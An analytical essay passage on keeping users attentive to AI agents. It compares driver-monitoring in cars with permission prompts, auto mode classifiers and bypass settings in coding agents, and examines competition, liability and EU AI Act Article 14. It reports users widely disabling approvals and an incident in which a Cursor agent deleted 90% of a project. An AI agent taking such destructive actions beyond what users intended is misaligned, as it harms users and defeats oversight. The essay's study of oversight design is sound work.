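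IIHS leaders have described the evidence differently. Jessica Jermakian said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that "we don't see a benefit" from adaptive cruise control and lane centering, the main parts of partial automation. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation can make driving safer but that he worried about distraction. Both could be right if the technology helps drivers who keep watching the road and harms those who stop.

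Front crash prevention has a much clearer record. It warns the driver of a hazard ahead and can brake by itself, and Motor1 reports that it has halved front-to-rear collisions. Because the car can brake even if the driver doesn't react, much of the protection doesn't depend on the driver staying attentive for hours. This is a reason for agent designers to put a hard limit on an agent's payments before they work on getting users to monitor those payments.

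### An agent can usually wait

A car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane while the driver finishes an email, so it needs a person who can respond within seconds. Most agents can simply pause. An agent that has prepared 14 invoices loses only time if it holds them until the user returns from lunch:

> **Paused before sending 14 emails**
>
> The files are renamed. Nothing will go to a client until you choose who should get each invoice.

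The user only has to pay attention when they answer, and the software can measure how accurate those answers are. They don't have to prove that they were watching while the agent renamed files.

A few tasks can't wait, such as buying concert tickets that are about to sell out or repairing a website that customers are using. The user can set a maximum price for the tickets in advance. The website repair may need someone to stay at the screen, as OpenAI's watch mode required on sensitive sites, but only for a short, clearly defined period. Drivers' behaviour over a month gives us strong reason not to expect the same vigilance every day.

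Escalating reminders would also be too slow for many agents. Even a strict system in a car allows several seconds before it responds to inattention, while an agent can delete a folder or send an email in less than a second. A user may also have four agents working in different windows, or one working overnight, while a driver has only one road to watch. Nobody can supervise agents like these by watching them, so any check has to come before the action and hold it until the user answers.

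### Signals that users can fake

If software treats mouse movement as evidence of attention, users will learn to move the mouse, as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Users who must wait ten seconds before approving an action may spend the time reading something else. Random timing would make a check harder to anticipate but more disruptive. It is better to ask a question the user can answer only by understanding the action, such as which client ordered the 40 folding chairs.

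The software should put that question beside the invoice. Tesla's reminders made drivers look away from the road, and a warning in a separate window could likewise make an agent's user look away from the invoice.

Car designers have also learned that people need to be able to make small corrections. When a driver adjusts the steering, some systems pause and then carry on, whereas Autopilot switched its steering off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of cars that allow shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey compared owners of different cars and asked what they would do, so the steering design may not explain the whole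 gap. The idea is still easy to copy, and a user should be able to correct one file name without cancelling the agent's whole task.

Lockouts are easier to justify for agents than for cars, since the software can withdraw one dangerous power and leave the rest. For example, if a user repeatedly misses planted checks, the agent could keep drafting emails but require a colleague's approval to send them. Fast approvals alone would be a poor reason for a lockout, because some users are quick and correct. Most drivers in the Tesla study never triggered a lockout, so a strict penalty like this need not bother many people.

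### Annoyance and privacy

The Tesla drivers received a reminder about every three miles, or every three minutes at 60 mph. A driver already in the seat needs only a moment to nudge the wheel. At that rate, a user who has left an agent running to do other work would have to come back 20 times an hour, which would defeat most of the purpose of delegating.

Closer monitoring also collects more personal information. A torque sensor records little except movements of the wheel, while a camera records the driver's face. A webcam in someone's home could capture their family as well. A vendor could reduce this risk by processing the images on the user's computer and storing none of them, but users would have to trust that it did.

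The measurement might be poor despite the intrusion. For about a third of the first-stage reminders, trained researchers who watched the Tesla videos could not tell where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. Office lighting is better, but the camera would still show only where the user looked.

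## Whether demanding safeguards can survive competition

A safeguard that takes up users' time may disappear from the market even if it works, because people who dislike an agent's prompts can turn them off or switch to a rival product the same day. Drivers who dislike a car's reminders, by contrast, usually have to put up with them until they buy another car.

The pessimistic argument is that users feel friction at once but rarely notice the harm it prevents. If a user sees 50 prompts each working day, one in 5,000 of them dangerous, and spends ten seconds on each, a rival product with no prompts would save that user about 2.8 hours over 20 working days. The chance that no dangerous request would come up in that time is 82%, in which case the rival would look better in every way. Customers who choose after a month's trial would mostly choose the rival, including those who later lose far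 more than they saved.

A vendor can show users some of the harm its software prevents, for example by telling them that it held an email because Hadley's invoice was addressed to Harlow. That helps with common mistakes, but with rare ones the software would have nothing to report for months. A running count of "threats blocked" would be another reassurance cue.

### Why honesty may not win customers

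A careful vendor that exposes its rivals' hidden risks can still fail to win customers. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). In their model, some customers overlook a product's hidden costs, while others foresee and avoid them.

Suppose a hotel room costs £100 to provide. Half the guests overlook the hotel's inflated charges for extras and overpay by £40 each, so the hotel makes an average of £20 per guest from them. Competition then pushes the room price down to £80. Guests who know about the charges avoid them with £10 worth of effort, such as bringing their own food.

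| | Hotel with hidden charges | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | £80 | £100 |
| Total for a guest who overlooks the charges | £120 | £100 |
| Total for a guest who avoids them, including effort | £90 | £100 |

If the honest hotel advertises its rival's charges, the rival's overpaying guests learn that they could save £20 by switching. But they also learn that they could save £30 by staying and bringing their own food, so the honest hotel has paid for an advertisement that encourages them to stay with its rival.

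Agent vendors don't normally profit when users lose files, so the model doesn't apply exactly. But skipping a check makes a product faster, which works like a discount. Suppose the less careful agent saves its user £20 of time a month, and users who trust its undo feature lose £40 of work a month on average. If £10 worth of effort on backups prevents those losses, an informed user should choose the faster agent and make backups. If the more careful agent's vendor paid to inform that user of the risk, the user would be safer but the vendor would lose the sale.

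Honesty with users is more profitable when they can't protect themselves cheaply. A backup can't recall a sent email, and if checking every recipient by hand cost £30 a month, an informed user would prefer a slower agent that checks for them. But when a mistake mainly hurts the user's client, even a well-informed user may choose the faster agent.

### How users escape the prompts

Many users keep a product but switch off its prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run shell commands without asking. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice can do almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

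In addition, 62% had either used bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These figures don't show that most users had stopped caring about safety. A user who clicks "don't ask again" may be allowing one harmless command, and bypass mode is reasonable inside a disposable container with nothing valuable in it. A few heavy users could also account for many of the bypass sessions. Anthropic published the numbers to support its move to auto mode, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly prompts were working.

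OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no checks. Trębacz and colleagues argue that friction harms security because frustrated users switch to full access or write rules that are far too broad.

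In one of Zhong and colleagues' incident reports, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Some users want to be asked for permission. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of practitioners said they refuse blanket permission, although 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time. A careful product could serve the minority who refuse, but a vendor seeking the largest market would not design its default for them.

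### Where the defaults have moved

Default settings show how vendors have responded. In early 2026, agents still normally got approval by asking the user. The table shows what four coding agents do now when an action needs a check.

| Product | Default for new sessions | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A classifier reviews the action. | Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, then extended it to every plan. |
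| Cursor | Shell commands run in a sandbox where possible. A classifier reviews other actions that are not on an approved list. | In May 2026 Cursor made this the recommended default and closed "Ask Every Time" to new users. |
| Codex | The agent works freely inside a sandbox and asks the user before leaving it. | OpenAI added automated review as an option in April 2026. |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | The user approves actions that existing rules do not allow. | Microsoft now offers automated review and "Allow all" as options. |

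Cursor's *Run Modes* says new users can still be asked for approval every time if they leave their approved list empty. Separate protections can also require approval for deletions, changes to files outside the project and browser use. Cursor had already been moving away from asking each time. Version 2.0 recommended running commands in a sandbox instead, according to a forum thread titled *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*.

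Manual approval is still Copilot's default, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default, smarter agents* reported in June that Autopilot, which approves every action, was on by default, but this probably meant that the option had become available to everyone. Sessions that work in a separate copy of the project are an exception and always use "Allow all". The copy keeps the agent's edits away from the user's working files, but it does not by itself stop a command from sending data elsewhere.

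Copilot's manual-approval default is under pressure. GitHub's spring releases added settings that skip approvals (GitHub, 2026). *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a review in Visual Studio Magazine, called the default "high-friction" after the agent stopped nine times in one test. A reviewer can notice those stops in an afternoon but can't observe a disaster they might one day prevent.

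Codex can ask for approval without overburdening users partly because its sandbox handles most actions without a prompt. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a sensible way to vary friction with risk. Codex recommends letting the agent edit files when the folder is under version control, which makes edits easy to reverse, and limiting it to read-only access when the folder isn't. In the desktop app, users must turn on automated review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu, according to OpenAI's permissions guide.

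So competition has led vendors to remove many prompts, but none of these vendors has made unchecked access the general default. Two of them replaced the user's approval with a check that takes less effort from the user, and auto mode did better than human reviewers in Anthropic's own tests. For some users the new default is stricter than what they had before. Auto mode suspends rules as broad as "allow anything that runs through Python", so a classifier now checks those commands for users who had written such a rule. But users who had already made bypass mode their default can decline the change.

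Vendors also make it easy to turn off manual approval. Claude Code can add "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to a prompt for a shell command, so one click approves the command and removes most later prompts. Cursor went further, with a pre-ticked box in its approval prompt that changed the user's general setting. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that this violated consent, and the reply conceded that the design wasn't clear enough.

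### Two safeguards that annoyed the public

In the 1974 model year, new American cars came with an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Federal rules had led carmakers across the industry to fit it, so no firm could win customers by leaving it out. It also increased belt use. In roadside observations at the time, drivers of the new cars wore belts about twice as often as drivers of the previous year's models.

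Owners hated the seat-belt interlock. The sensor could register a bag of groceries or a dog as an unbelted passenger, and some people disconnected the system. In October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale, Congress barred regulators from requiring interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

A common rule can therefore stop vendors from competing by dropping a safeguard, but the public may still reject the safeguard. The interlock inconvenienced drivers on every trip, even across a car park, and its false alarms gave them a legitimate reason to complain. A rule that made agents ask before every file edit would probably fail for the same reasons. A rule that made them ask before paying new recipients would interrupt people much less often, and people could see its purpose.

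Microsoft had a milder version of this experience with Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007. Its new User Account Control feature darkened the screen and asked for confirmation whenever a program requested administrator rights. Apple mocked it in a television advertisement in which a bodyguard kept interrupting a man representing the PC to ask whether to "cancel or allow". The advertisement fits the pessimistic argument, since a rival was using the lack of such interruptions as a selling point.

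But Microsoft aimed the prompts partly at software makers. Many programs requested administrator rights they didn't need, and prompts that annoyed customers gave the makers a reason to fix this. Microsoft reported in October 2008 that the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen from about 775,000 to 168,000. Windows 7, released in 2009, let users choose among four levels of prompting. By default, it no longer showed a prompt when users changed Windows settings themselves.

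The reduction weakened security. While Windows 7 was still in testing, researchers showed that malicious software could use the new exemption to turn the prompts off without the user's knowledge. Microsoft then required confirmation for turning them off.

User Account Control survived in a weaker form, and some of its benefit came from pressuring software makers to need fewer approvals, which didn't depend on users reading the prompts. Agent prompts could put similar pressure on companies that make tools for agents. For example, an email service could offer access that only lets an agent reply to existing contacts, which would need fewer approvals than access to the whole account. However, Microsoft could annoy users for nearly three years because replacing an operating system is expensive and difficult. Agents are easier to replace, so their vendors have much less time before users leave.

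### Buyers who do not see the prompts

Chrome is a more hopeful precedent. It remained the most widely used browser while Google phased out its padlock icon, so a vendor can remove reassurance cues without driving users away. This is weaker evidence that demanding safeguards can survive competition, because removing an icon takes none of the user's time.

Business buyers are more willing than individual users to pay for safeguards that slow people down, because the company bears the loss when an agent erases its database, and the person who signs the contract doesn't have to click through the prompts. A seat-belt interlock can be acceptable for similar reasons when parents buy a car for a teenager. General Motors has sold cars with an optional setting for young drivers that delays shifting out of park until the driver buckles up.

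Agent vendors have begun to build controls for these buyers:

- GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that a company's administrators could stop Copilot from skipping permission prompts in two of its products.
- Microsoft shows employees the settings their employer has blocked, but greys them out.
- Cursor lets administrators decide which approval modes staff can use and restrict what agents read outside the project.
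- Claude Code starts in manual mode for organisations that have a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Auto mode and bypass mode remain available.

These controls suggest that some large customers asked for them, but the vendors don't report how many administrators use them. Business buyers also want productivity. Garner Health used the same kind of central control to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping checks entirely. An employer may therefore get more safety from a safeguard that staff will leave on.

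Insurers could strengthen this demand. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the user's phone, before selling or renewing a policy. They could also require spending limits on agents or a second approver for large payments. An insurer could easily verify these from a settings file, but would struggle to check whether anyone reads the prompts.

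Liability can give vendors, and the companies that use their products, a reason to accept demanding safeguards. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. A company that can be held liable in this way has a reason to check what its agent sends to customers.

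In the European Union, a revised product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for the destruction of data that they don't use professionally, and a vendor can't exclude this liability by contract. A dialog that asks home users to accept responsibility may therefore protect the vendor less than it seems to. But the directive wouldn't cover a company's erased database, and it doesn't normally compensate for a misdirected payment. Contracts would still govern most of the harm that agents cause to businesses, and vendors usually use them to limit what they owe.

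### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a rare legal provision that mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

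"High-risk" covers systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, but one that edits code or emails invoices normally would not. If a company puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use, it may take on the provider's duties.

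The obligations were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a weak standard for preventing complacency. A provider could try to satisfy its requirement that overseers be aware of over-reliance with a paragraph in a training manual, and the experiments on disclaimers give little reason to think that would help. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Technical standards could add that requirement, much as driver-monitoring rules specify how a car must respond to an inattentive driver.

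Even so, the article removes part of the disadvantage of adding safeguards before competitors do. A firm that builds slower, better oversight into a recruitment agent would no longer compete in Europe against products with no oversight. The article changes almost nothing for ordinary office and coding agents.

### Which proposals a vendor can afford

The table ranks the six proposals from lowest to highest commercial cost. The order is a judgement based on how much of the user's time each takes and how vendors have behaved so far.

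| Proposal | Cost to the vendor | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review | Probably negative, since it removes interruptions | Any single vendor |
| Removing reassurance cues | Very low | Any single vendor |
| Disclosing undo limits and residual risk | Low for limits, higher for failure rates | A single vendor for limits, a common rule for comparable failure rates |
| Graded friction | Low for a few irreversible actions, high for strict minimums | A single vendor for the first, a large buyer or common rule for the second |
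| Keeping users involved | High | Mainly large buyers, or a common rule for high-stakes uses |
| Planted checks | Very high in consumer products, moderate at work | An employer |

Automated review comes first because vendors already compete to offer it. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code customers for the extra computing its review classifier uses. But commercial pressure may not make the classifier stricter, because users notice a needless block immediately and may never learn about a dangerous action it allowed.

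A vendor can easily drop a shield icon or a "safety net" slogan, losing almost nothing except a selling point. Stating the undo limit in an existing prompt is nearly as easy. Publishing a failure rate is harder, because a vendor that admits its classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands may lose customers to a rival that has measured nothing. Getting comparable figures therefore requires a common rule for all vendors.

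Graded friction can be popular if the vendor also removes low-value prompts. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, most people preferred well-timed pauses because the pauses saved them work. A vendor acting alone could drop prompts for renaming files and keep one before emailing 14 clients. A minimum level of friction that users can't lower is riskier commercially, because people who run into it will look for a product without it.

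Asking users to work out the answer themselves puts a vendor at a greater disadvantage. People tended to rate such designs lower than less protective ones, and users spend three and a half minutes answering the invoice question for a batch that a rival would send at once. An accountancy firm might insist on this safeguard for client invoices, but a vendor would struggle to impose it on all its customers.

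Planted checks come last because home users could lose trust in a vendor that secretly tests them, although an employer can agree on the checks with its staff.

An independent testing body could help before any law does. IIHS rates driver-monitoring systems, so buyers don't have to rely on what carmakers choose to disclose. A similar body could give every agent the same set of dangerous and routine tasks, then publish the share of dangerous actions that went through and the number of times each product interrupted the user during routine work. A vendor could then compete on safety without having to persuade customers that its rivals were unsafe. The tests would need hidden tasks that change regularly, or vendors would tune their products to pass them.
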